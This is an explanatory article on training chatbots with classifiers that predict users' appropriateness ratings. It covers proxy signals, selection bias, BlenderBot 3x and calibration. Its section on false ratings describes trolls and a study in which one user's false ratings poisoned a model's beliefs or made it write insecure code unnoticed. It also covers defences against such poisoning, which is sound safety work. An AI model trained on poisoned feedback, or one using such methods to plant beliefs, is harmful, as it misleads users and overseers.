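# Training chatbots with a classifier built from users' ratings of appropriateness

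## How a chatbot can learn from its users' ratings

As people use a chatbot, they form opinions about whether its messages are appropriate, meaning whether each one fits the conversation where it appears. Developers can collect these opinions, train a second program, called a classifier, to predict them, and use the predictions to change how the chatbot behaves. This technique is closely related to the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT and most other commercial chatbots, but a large difference is that the chatbot's own users do the judging.

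### Language models, fine-tuning and classifiers

The engine of a modern chatbot is a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that assigns probabilities to text. Text enters the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, until it draws a marker that ends the message. If $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is a reply made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

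$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A chatbot chooses partly at random at every step of writing a reply, so the same question can get different replies. Training is possible because changing the chatbot's parameters changes which replies are likely.

Pretraining gives the parameters their first useful values by adjusting them until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, warn that we can expect only so much from a model trained solely for this objective. If the text looks like an exam paper, for example, a good continuation of a question might be four more questions rather than an answer.

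Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model to change how it behaves. In one form, developers supply example replies and adjust the model's parameters so that it imitates them. Another form, reinforcement learning, does not require examples to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes replies to a prompt, the developers' system rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated replies more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. If jokes about illness receive low ratings, they become less frequent without the process storing a rule such as "do not joke about illness".

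The classifier supplies the ratings. A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, usually with a probability attached, as a spam filter does. Here the input is a conversation plus one chatbot reply, and the output is a score that predicts how a user would rate that reply. When developers use the score as a training signal, they usually call the classifier a reward model. It is often a language model with a small change at the output. For example, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, replaced the output layer of one of Meta's smaller Llama models so that it produced a single probability instead of the next token.

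### What makes a message appropriate

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the bookcase they assembled has just collapsed for the third time, and the chatbot replies, "Well, at least you'll have a story for dinner." Most people wouldn't object to that reply, and some would smile. The same reply would be awful if the user had written that their father fell this morning and is in hospital. It would be fine again if that second conversation took place in an app for writing comedy sketches, where the user was drafting lines for a character with terrible luck.

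An appropriateness rating applies to a message in its context. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of how to evaluate explanations, cites a 1972 definition by the sociolinguist Dell Hymes, in which appropriateness covers both the content of a remark and its wording, given the listener and the situation. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) divide context into the situation, the identities and roles of the people involved, and their culture. They imagine two apps that run on the same language model, one for technical support and one for comedy writing. Users accept a different set of norms depending on which app they open, although the model's abilities are the same in both.

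Whether a message is appropriate depends on the relationship between two people as much as on the setting. *Your spouse needs professional help* (2023) trained classifiers to recognise when a message was inappropriate for a given relationship. A close friend might be able to say the sentence in the title, for example, but a manager probably could not. Even a small model showed promise and the largest did best, but all of them could still get substantially better at using the relationship.

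Whether a reply is appropriate is a separate question from whether it is true. The bookcase reply asserts almost nothing, and an accurate survival statistic can be the wrong thing to give somebody who asked for distraction while waiting for a biopsy result. A reply can also be helpful but inappropriate, as when a chatbot solves a customer's billing problem while mocking them for having it. A fixed content rule, such as a ban on swearing, applies the same way in every context, whereas Leibo and colleagues would allow a comedy-writing app to curse but not an app for kindergarten teachers. They also distinguish appropriateness from moral goodness, pointing out that whole societies once considered the conduct that slavery involved to be appropriate.

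Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, which nobody can state precisely even though people agree about cases. Their example of an implicit norm is how close to stand to somebody in conversation. If much of what makes a message appropriate is also implicit, no guideline will capture it, even one that spells out the contexts, but a large set of rated examples might. This is probably the best argument for training on ratings. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a dialogue model of that name, treats safety and quality as a minimum and appropriateness as a further requirement. It similarly holds that no specific set of constraints could apply everywhere, because a degree of formality that is merely awkward in one culture matters a great deal in another.

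### The loop, and why it needs a classifier

Users give message-level ratings, which judge one chatbot message in the context of what came before it, or conversation-level ratings, which cover the whole conversation and usually come at the end. Developers train the classifier to predict these ratings, then use it to fine-tune the chatbot. The chatbot produces replies, the classifier scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. With less effort, developers can instead leave the chatbot unchanged, have it generate several candidate replies each time and send the one that scores best. After fine-tuning, users rate the new chatbot's messages, and developers use those ratings to train the next classifier, because the new chatbot writes messages unlike the ones the old classifier was trained on.

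Meta has run a similar cycle on a large scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the models behind the company's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

Chatbot training uses predicted ratings mainly because fine-tuning works on replies that no user has seen. Han and colleagues ran on the order of 10,000 training steps, with 128 items in each step and four candidate replies at a time. If each item was one prompt, that makes roughly five million replies, all of which needed scores within a day or two. No group of users could rate that many so quickly, and users rate only a small fraction of what they do read (about one message in a thousand drew a heart reaction in Han and colleagues' data). A classifier can score every reply, though some of its scores will be wrong.

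Scores could also come from asking a strong general-purpose language model, rather than users, which reply is better. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give some reason to doubt that this is enough. They planted errors in good answers, such as a swapped cause and effect, and had a model revise each answer twice, once with a simulated user's remark about the error and once without. They then selected the 205 cases in which only the revision made with the remark fixed the error, and showed both revisions to a strong AI judge. The judge preferred the corrected revision 54.6% of the time. It did better on revisions by a smaller model, preferring the corrected one 80.9% of the time. With real users' feedback it did worse, at 34% and 54%, but those two figures are less reliable because the automated check of whether a revision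 had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations.

The same experiments also showed that some critical feedback reflects a user's own preferences rather than a fault in the response. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later objected that it should be vegan. That is a reasonable preference, but it doesn't make the recipe wrong for everyone else. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the critical feedback in real conversations, it classified only 47.9% as applicable to anyone asking the same question.

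### Users and paid annotators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on hired annotators, rather than the chatbot's users, to compare replies under written guidelines. The standard reference, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine replies, which yields six to 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on comparisons for some 33,000 prompts, then fine-tuned the language model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly.

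Comparing replies is easier than grading them, and Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is common practice to train on rankings. However, a ranking shows only that the winning reply is better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be bad. Ouyang and colleagues' training procedure uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so adding the same constant to every score would change nothing. A reward model trained this way can rank one condolence message above another without containing any information on whether either was acceptable. A user who rates a single message on a stated scale provides that information.

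Annotators also have a different role from users and know different things. Leibo and colleagues compare hired raters to a jury, which applies a central authority's rubric rather than its own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had not written the prompts and might misread what the writer wanted. They did have contractors mark replies as "inappropriate for customer assistant", which is a judgement of appropriateness, but only for one fixed role. A user knows why they asked, what mood they were in and whether they found a joke funny. But users are not screened or given a rubric, and people who rate answers to their own prompts may favour replies that agree with them. Lambert therefore lists it as an open question whether the prompt's author should do the rating at all.

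Researchers at Meta have disagreed about how much training should rely on signals from users. Han and colleagues argue that it should use these signals because expert annotators may not reflect everyday users' priorities. Nie and colleagues kept trained annotators' preferences as the main reward and made user signals secondary, because the user data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The two groups are closer in practice than in argument, since Han and colleagues also gave more weight to annotators' preferences. In their training runs, a helpfulness model trained on annotators' comparisons had a weight of 0.7, while the classifier built from users' reactions had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3.

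### What deployed systems record

Most deployed chatbots record proxy signals, which are user actions that stand in for a judgement of appropriateness, and never ask for the judgement itself. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides feedback into explicit feedback, such as ratings and corrections, and implicit feedback, which a system derives from behaviour such as clicks and skips. A thumbs-up is explicit by this definition, but it is still a proxy for appropriateness because the button doesn't specify what the user is rating. The user may mean that the answer was correct or funny, or may just be saying thank you.

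Companies use different signals. Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions. Nie and colleagues tried five signals: hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes shaping ChatGPT with written principles together with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Anthropic's Claude has the same two buttons, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses the clicks, cautions that the people who press them are self-selected. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings too sparse for a coding assistant named Cider Chat and estimated satisfaction from the sentiment of the programmers' messages.

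Each proxy biases the result in its own way. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often give one to end a conversation warmly. Their classifier tended to give valid refusals low scores, since people seldom react warmly even to a fitting refusal. Their training data also counted every message without a heart as a negative example, so a suitable answer that someone read and used without reacting counted as a failure. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to still be using Meta AI in their second week, which is evidence about loyalty. A classifier that performs well on this data is good at predicting hearts. How much this reveals about appropriateness depends on how closely the two are correlated, and they can differ when a reply pleases someone but harms them.

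The clearest exception is MILABOT, a system that Serban, Sankar and colleagues built for an Amazon competition and described in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017). Paid crowdworkers read part of a conversation with four candidate replies and scored the appropriateness of each reply from 1 to 5, which produced nearly 200,000 labels. However, these crowdworkers had not taken part in the conversations. The actual users, who spoke to MILABOT through Amazon's Echo speaker, could only rate the whole conversation out of five when it ended.

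Even when people are asked directly how appropriate a reply is, their ratings depend on how the question is worded. On MILABOT's scale, a 5 meant "highly appropriate and interesting", and an acceptable but uninteresting reply got a 3. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020) also had people rate appropriateness from 1 to 5, and defined it for them as fluency, coherence and interestingness. A tactful but dull reply to the user whose father is in hospital would lose points on either scale.

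## Collecting users' judgements of messages

### What the question asks

A classifier learns to predict the answers people gave, so the meaning of its score depends on how the question was worded. Researchers at Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, built a classifier around an unusual question. *Detecting Inappropriate Messages on Sensitive Topics that Could Harm a Company's Reputation* (Babakov, Logacheva and colleagues, 2021) describes their aim of detecting messages that are unacceptable without being toxic. Skoltech's *Neural model seeks 'inappropriateness' to reduce chatbot awkwardness* (2021) gives the example of a chatbot that politely and helpfully discusses ways to commit suicide.

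In *Beyond Plain Toxic*, Babakov, Logacheva and Panchenko (2022) asked raters whether a message could harm a company's reputation if an employee or a corporate chatbot had sent it. They explain that people would struggle to agree on an informal definition of inappropriateness, and report acceptably high agreement on the reputation question.

But a question whose answer people can agree on may not be the one the developer cares about. Suppose a customer asks a phone company's chatbot whether a rival sells the same plan for less, and the chatbot truthfully says yes. The customer would probably call that reply appropriate, while a rater thinking about the company's reputation might not. A classifier trained on that rater's answers would steer the chatbot away from a reply its users want.

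The team's choice of messages also affected what the classifier learned to detect. The legal and public relations departments of Mobile TeleSystems, a Russian telecommunications company, helped list 18 sensitive topics, including politics, religion, gambling and suicide. The team took sentences on these topics from lightly moderated Russian websites, because inappropriate messages are rare in ordinary text and labelling arbitrary ones would have wasted money. They also removed openly toxic sentences, because the classifier might otherwise have learned to detect little besides swear words. Raters still had to separate appropriate from inappropriate messages within each topic. For example, an advertisement for a bookmaker's odds counted as inappropriate, but a remark that the law blocks a bookmaker's website did not.

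Skoltech announced a corpus of about 163,000 sentences labelled for appropriateness and some 33,000 on sensitive topics, but Babakov and colleagues report 33,904 labelled for appropriateness and 124,597 for topic in the extended version. According to the announcement, the classifier correctly guessed in 89% of cases which messages the raters considered inappropriate. That is a good result for such a subtle judgement, but it measures agreement with paid raters about a company's reputation. The raters judged sentences from websites rather than replies in their own conversations.

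The layout of the questions affects people's answers, as does the wording. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) hired 917 people to label the same 3,000 tweets and randomly assigned them to five versions of the task. One version showed the labels "hate speech" and "offensive language" on a single screen and let people tick either, both or neither. These raters called 51.6% of tweets offensive. In another version, people judged a whole batch for offensive language before going through it again for hate speech, and they called 59.0% offensive. The share labelled as hate speech also varied, from 26.8% to 33.5%.

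Classifiers trained on the labels differed too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier from the single-screen version scored between 0.68 and 0.75 for agreement with the other four about offensive language, while those four scored 0.86 or more with one another. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. A chatbot's feedback menu, which shows several complaints at once, has a similar layout.

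### Scales, raters and timing

A yes/no question is quick to answer, but it gives a slightly stiff condolence the same label as a cruel one if the user says no to both. A five-point scale can record the difference, although one user's 3 may be another's 4. Babakov and colleagues caution that a finer scale can confuse raters and doesn't reduce their biases. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also offer two choices, but by far the most common outcome is that the user clicks neither.

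A flag is more informative when it comes with a reason, since off-topic and rude replies need different fixes. But if users choose the reason from a menu, the right one has to be on it. When the Skoltech team showed people several texts in a row about weapons without offering "weapons" as an option, people tended to pick something remotely similar, such as "crime". The team also split its 18 topics into three lists of six because choosing from all 18 was too demanding. A reasonable compromise for a chatbot is probably to ask "Was this reply appropriate here?" and offer a short menu of reasons only to people who answer no.

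Who rates messages depends on why people use the chatbot. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users came to a website to compare language models, so their conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. WildChat users got free access to a model in exchange for sharing their conversations, which are longer and closer to everyday needs. A chatbot trained on feedback from LMSYS users would learn mostly from people who were testing it. Raters' backgrounds also matter, because groups differ in what they find appropriate.

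The timing of a rating affects what the user can base it on. A user who rates a message immediately has only the message and their first reaction to consider. If they rate it a day later, they know whether the advice worked, but they may have forgotten the wording. A rating at the end of a conversation also doesn't show which message led to it.

Developers also have to choose between keeping a rating button on the screen and asking users to rate particular messages. A button collects ratings only from users who choose to click it. If the chatbot instead asks about a random sample of messages, the developer controls which messages users are asked to rate, though users can still ignore the request.

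### Why the rated messages misrepresent the rest

Users rarely click the rating buttons. In nine weeks of logs from Google's coding assistant, *Reading Between the Lines* found thumbs ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users also express opinions in their next message, but these are mostly complaints. About 7% of turns contained negative sentiment and 1% positive, probably because programmers have to describe a problem to get it fixed but don't need to comment on a good answer. *WildReward* (2026) found the same imbalance in 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed no feedback and 17% were negative, leaving about 1% positive. Some of the complaints were unjustified, such as objections to a correct refusal.

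Selection bias arises when the chance that somebody rates a message depends on what they think of it. Let $q$ be the true share of messages that are appropriate, $r_+$ the chance that a user rates an appropriate message and $r_-$ the chance that a user rates an inappropriate one. If everyone who rates does so honestly, then

$$\text{positive share of ratings} = \frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}$$

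This equals $q$ only when the two rates are the same (or when every message is of one kind).

Suppose a chatbot sends 10,000 messages, of which 9,000 are appropriate. Users rate 1% of the appropriate messages and 6% of the others. That produces 90 positive ratings and 60 negative ones, so 60% of the ratings are positive even though 90% of the messages are appropriate. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 60%.

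Counting the silent users doesn't solve the problem, because users may leave a message unrated whether or not they approve of it. The estimate becomes 99.4% if the developer treats every unrated message as approved, and 0.9% if the developer treats silence as disapproval, as Han and colleagues did with messages that drew no heart. Hearts suited them partly because there were enough of them and they were easy to interpret as positive, but this doesn't show whether the messages that attract hearts resemble the ones that don't.

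The bias can also make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose the chatbot starts ending its messages more affectionately, and satisfied users become twice as likely to rate them. Positive ratings rise from 90 to 180, while negative ratings stay at 60. The positive share rises from 60% to 75%, even though the number of appropriate messages hasn't changed.

If the rates at which users click depend only on whether a message is appropriate, a classifier's scores will be too low but will still rank messages in the right order, so a classifier is less vulnerable than an average in this respect. But the rates probably also depend on things like the topic and the user's mood, in which case the classifier partly learns what makes people click.

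Correcting the average requires knowing how much likelier dissatisfied users are to respond. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\text{positive ratings}}{\text{negative ratings}} \times \frac{r_-}{r_+}$$

With 90 positive and 60 negative ratings, the correct ratio of 6 gives the true figure of 90%, while a guess of 3 gives 82% and a guess of 10 gives 94%. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which ratio is correct.

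*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a deployed system whose ratings were 34% positive when its true quality was estimated at 83%. To test possible corrections, Morandi and Viswanathan ran a simulation in which the true share of good replies was known. Of 20,000 model replies, 62.5% counted as good because another language model had given them at least 7 out of 10. The simulated users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating on a bad reply as on a good one, and only 26% of their ratings were positive.

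A standard remedy is to estimate quality within each topic and then weight the topics by how often they occur. This raised the estimate only to between 36% and 38%, because dissatisfied users were overrepresented within each topic too. Morandi and Viswanathan raised it further, to 55%, with a plausible range of 38% to 72%, by also assuming that satisfied users rate around 7% of replies and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond.

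They describe these assumptions as facts that an operator can read off a dashboard. That seems too optimistic, because a dashboard shows how many thumbs-ups arrive per message, and working out how many arrive per *good* message requires the quantity they are trying to estimate. The simulation also favoured their method, because it drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from between 2% and 12%, which made the average exactly the assumed 7%. When they simulated users who were equally likely to rate good and bad replies, the correction gave an error of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

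A more dependable check is to pay people to judge messages drawn at random, whether or not users rated them. This introduces the annotators' own misunderstandings, but the sample no longer depends on which messages users chose to rate.

### BlenderBot 3x

Meta made such a comparison with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. The full dataset contains more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used the data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Their analysis covers the 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, in which the chatbot sent about 2.8 million messages.

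Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons. About 31% of users gave feedback, and 19% of conversations contained at least one reaction. Users liked 2.3% of the chatbot's messages and disliked 2.2%.

Xu and colleagues then had three crowdworkers judge each sampled message as good or bad. They also classed a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise. About a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. The table gives the percentage of messages that a majority of the crowdworkers considered good.

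| User's reaction | Share of chatbot's messages | Good, all conversations | Good, standard | Good, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 2.26% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Disliked: nonsensical | 1.04% | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked: off topic | 0.85% | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Disliked: other | 0.21% | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| Disliked: inappropriate | 0.10% | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |

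The users' reactions show a clear selection bias. About half were likes, whereas crowdworkers judged 83.1% of the chatbot's messages good. Assuming the crowdworkers were right, this gap would arise if users were nearly five times as likely to react to a bad message as to a good one.

Likes were less informative than dislikes. Crowdworkers approved of 82.5% of the messages that got no reaction, so a like raised the chance of their approval by only seven percentage points. A complaint that a message was off topic lowered it by 44. But crowdworkers thought more than half of the messages that users marked "nonsensical" were good. Some of those users may have clicked carelessly, but others may have known something the crowdworkers didn't, such as what their own question meant.

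Users gave inappropriateness as the reason for fewer than one dislike in 20. On the menu, the word covered only rude or offensive messages, whereas Hymes's definition also covers off-topic replies. A developer looking for rude or offensive messages would learn little from the likes and dislikes alone. Users also left most such messages unflagged. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, about ten times the share that users had flagged.

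Xu and colleagues next trained classifiers to label messages as good or bad, and tested them on messages about which all three crowdworkers agreed. A classifier trained on about 94,000 user reactions was right 80.7% of the time. One trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgements reached 88.8%, and one trained on both sets, with suspicious user feedback removed, reached 89.2%. The users' reactions added little accuracy on this test, but the crowdworkers' judgements also served as the correct answers, so a classifier could not score higher by learning something that only users knew.

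To train BlenderBot 3x, the team used a classifier to label the messages from the deployment, including the unrated ones, then made the good messages more probable and the bad ones less probable. They ran three rounds of this process. Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the old model's replies good and 94.4% of the new one's. When the team let the public use both models, likes rose from 2.12% to 3.47% of messages and dislikes fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. But users marked more of the new model's messages as nonsensical or repetitive, though the numbers were small.

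This doesn't establish how much the users' ratings contributed, since the final classifier also learned from crowdworkers and existing safety datasets. An experiment with a smaller model provides better evidence. The team scored each version by the share of its replies that their best classifier labelled appropriate. The original model scored 83.3%, and training directly on users' thumbs ratings raised this to 85.1%. When the team instead trained a classifier on those ratings and used it to label every message, the score was 89.5%, close to the 90.4% they got with the help of crowdworkers and safety data. The users' ratings were therefore useful mostly after a classifier had extended them to messages that nobody had rated.

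### False ratings

Some users deliberately give false ratings because they think it's funny or want the chatbot to behave badly. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of separating such "trolls" from "helpers". They simulated users who each submitted about ten messages labelled safe or unsafe, and trained a classifier on 200 of these messages. When all the users were helpers, the classifier misclassified 4% of a clean test set. When half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, it misclassified 31%.

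The most effective defences in this test rely on cross-checking. The developer divides the labelled messages into parts, trains a classifier on all parts but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. Repeating this for every part gives each message a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on its label. The developer can then discard every label that conflicts with its prediction, which reduced the error rate from 31% to 19%, or discard all labels from users with too many conflicts. The second method worked less well, with an error rate of 23%, because even a troll labels some messages correctly.

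Ju and colleagues got the best results by combining methods, removing the worst users entirely and, for everyone else, only the conflicting labels. This reduced the error rate to 12%, compared with the 8% that perfect knowledge of the trolls would have given. It also worked well against trolls who marked everything safe, marked everything unsafe or answered at random. A user's record helps because one odd label could be a mistake, but eight odd labels out of ten probably aren't.

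No method helped against trolls who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21% in this case, and removing suspicious users raised it to 38%. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the classifier used to check the labels had little chance to learn that they were wrong.

Cleaning also removes some honest users' feedback. Of the examples that the combined method removed in the main test, only 54% were troll examples. The method detects when a person disagrees with the prediction but not the reason, so a sincere user with unusual standards may look just like a troll. BlenderBot's feedback may not have contained much deliberate falsehood. Removing suspicious users improved the classifier trained on user reactions only from 80.7% to 82.0%, and Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback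 was genuine even in adversarial conversations.

A person with a particular aim is more worrying than a crowd of pranksters. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in simulations that one ordinary user, who could only write messages and rate replies, could change which claims a model trained on the feedback presents as true, or make it write less secure code. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the change. The effect depended mainly on the number of false ratings rather than their share, and adding thousands of honest ratings did not cancel it.

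The evidence for this is limited, because Hillel and colleagues used small open models and trained them directly on the ratings, without a separate classifier. False claims that the model often picked when choosing between two answers mostly didn't appear when it answered freely, though the insecure code did. Still, if the number of dishonest ratings matters more than their share, a developer can't rely on having many honest users. An obvious precaution is to limit how much any one person contributes. The Skoltech team did this for variety, allowing each worker at most 500 tasks in 12 hours. They also mixed in questions with known answers and banned people who got too many wrong or answered too fast to have read them. A developer can copy the limit, but users who volunteer their opinions are unlikely to take a test first.

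### Consent and privacy

A rating of a message is of little use without the conversation that led up to it, so a user who clicks thumbs-down may also share details of their illness or marriage, perhaps without realising it. BlenderBot's users agreed to terms that allowed Meta to release their conversations for research, and a checkbox that stayed on the screen let them withhold a conversation. They also agreed not to type personal information, and Xu and colleagues removed identifying details before crowdworkers saw the text. Babakov and colleagues replaced nicknames, email addresses and numbers with placeholders, and Nie and colleagues describe automatic checks for identifying information that run before annotation or training.

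Such checks can miss things, since a story may identify a person without naming them. Letting people opt out is right, but it adds another selection effect. Users who withhold a conversation probably discussed something painful or embarrassing, and an inappropriate reply would hurt most in those conversations.

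## Training the classifier on rated messages

### From a conversation to a probability

Each training example consists of the conversation so far, one of the chatbot's replies, and a label that records the user's rating. If users answered a yes/no question, the label is 1 for an appropriate reply and 0 for an inappropriate one. For the heart classifier that Han and colleagues trained at Meta, each example held up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, and the chatbot's reply.

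The classifier usually starts as a trained language model. As a language model reads text, it computes several thousand numbers that summarise the text, and its output layer converts them into a probability for each possible next token. Developers replace that layer with a classification head, which multiplies each of the numbers by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. This gives a single number, $u$, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

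$$\sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The probability is 0.5 when $u$ is 0, 0.88 when $u$ is 2, and 0.12 when $u$ is −2. The weights in the head start out random, but the rest of the model has already learned in pretraining to treat "Dad fell this morning" as bad news, so the model only has to learn from the ratings what people think of the replies.

A developer with few ratings can first train the classifier on other annotated dialogues. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes a classifier trained to distinguish a task assistant's appropriate replies from its inappropriate ones, first on a large annotated collection of dialogues and then on annotated examples of the assistant's specific task.

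Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives a low probability to the right answer. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy, which Nie and colleagues used for most of their classifiers of user signals:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,s \log \sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log\big(1-\sigma(u(x,y))\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the reply, $u(x,y)$ is the number from the classification head, $s$ is the label and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Because $s$ is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero. If the user approved of the reply, the loss is 0.11 when the classifier gave approval a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gave 0.5, and 4.6 when it gave 0.01. The loss is therefore much larger for confident mistakes than for uncertain ones. The slope of the loss with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u) - s$, so when the predicted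 probability of approval is 0.9, a dislike pushes $u$ down nine times as hard as a like pushes it up.

The loss also determines what a perfectly trained classifier would output. Suppose many people could rate the same reply in the same conversation, and a share $a$ of those who would rate it approve. If the classifier outputs $p$, its average loss is

$$-\big[a\log p + (1-a)\log(1-p)\big]$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $p$ is $-a/p + (1-a)/(1-p)$, which is zero only when $p = a$. The ideal output is therefore the average rating among the people who would rate the reply. If 70% of raters would approve of the joke about the collapsed bookcase, the ideal output is 0.7.

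People who would never rate the reply don't affect this average unless the developer also labels unrated replies. Han and colleagues labelled these 0, so the ideal output of their classifier, P[Love], is the share of all readers who would give the reply a heart.

### Correcting for rare ratings

A random sample of a million Meta AI messages would contain only about a thousand with hearts. Training on it would waste most of the computation on messages without hearts. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) add in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that some models tend to neglect the rare class. The common remedy is to keep every rare example and only a random fraction of the others. Han and colleagues raised the share of messages with hearts from 0.1% to 10%, which gave them 100,000 examples with hearts and 900,000 without.

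A classifier trained on this mixture will overestimate how often people give hearts. Live use has 999 messages without a heart for every one with a heart, but the training set has only nine for every one, so each training message without a heart represents 111 live ones. If 20 training messages each score 0.5, and the scores are right for the training set, ten have hearts and ten don't. The live equivalent is ten messages with hearts and 1,110 without, so the true probability of a heart is 10/1,120, or about 0.9%.

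The general correction uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Let $\gamma$ be the classifier's output, $p$ the true probability in live use, and $\pi_0$ the share of heartless messages that the developer kept, here $9/999 \approx 0.009$. Discarding the rest multiplies the odds of a heart by $1/\pi_0$:

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{\pi_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

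Solving for $p$ gives the formula that Phelps and colleagues quote:

$$p = \frac{\gamma\,\pi_0}{1-\gamma+\gamma\,\pi_0}$$

The correction is even simpler before the sigmoid, because $u$ is the logarithm of the odds. The developer adds $\log \pi_0$, about −4.7, to every $u$.

| Classifier's output | True probability of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10% |
| 0.50 | 0.89% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

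A higher output always means a higher true probability, so a developer who only wants the best of several replies can skip the correction. But the correction can change which of two chatbots has the higher average. Suppose every reply from one chatbot scores 0.5, while half of another chatbot's replies score 0.9 and half score 0.05. The first chatbot has the higher average score, 0.5 against 0.475. After the correction, the first should receive hearts on 0.9% of its messages and the second on 3.8%.

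### Ranking and calibration

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is nearly useless for a label this rare. A program that always predicts "no heart" is 99.9% accurate. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the messages that receive hearts and 25% of those that don't. In a million messages, it flags 800 that receive hearts and 249,750 that don't. Its accuracy is only 75%, but it has learned something, because the messages it flags are about three times as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

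A better measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two liked replies score 0.8 and 0.4, and three others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the liked reply scores higher in five of the six pairs of one liked reply and one other, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Changing the share of positive examples doesn't change the expected result, so developers can compare classifiers across periods when users click more or less often.

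AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't reveal whether a score of 0.3 really means a 30% chance. That property is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the messages that it scores at 0.3, 30% turn out to be positive, and likewise for every other score. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier falls short. The developer sorts the messages into bins by score and computes

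$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert o_b - c_b\rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of messages in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $o_b$ is the share of the bin that is positive and $c_b$ is the bin's average score. Suppose 800 messages have an average score of 0.1 and users like 8% of them, while 200 have an average of 0.6 and users like 40%. The ECE is $0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.2$, or 0.056.

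Calibration alone is not enough. A program that gave every message a score of 0.001 could be perfectly calibrated for hearts, but its scores would not distinguish any message from another.

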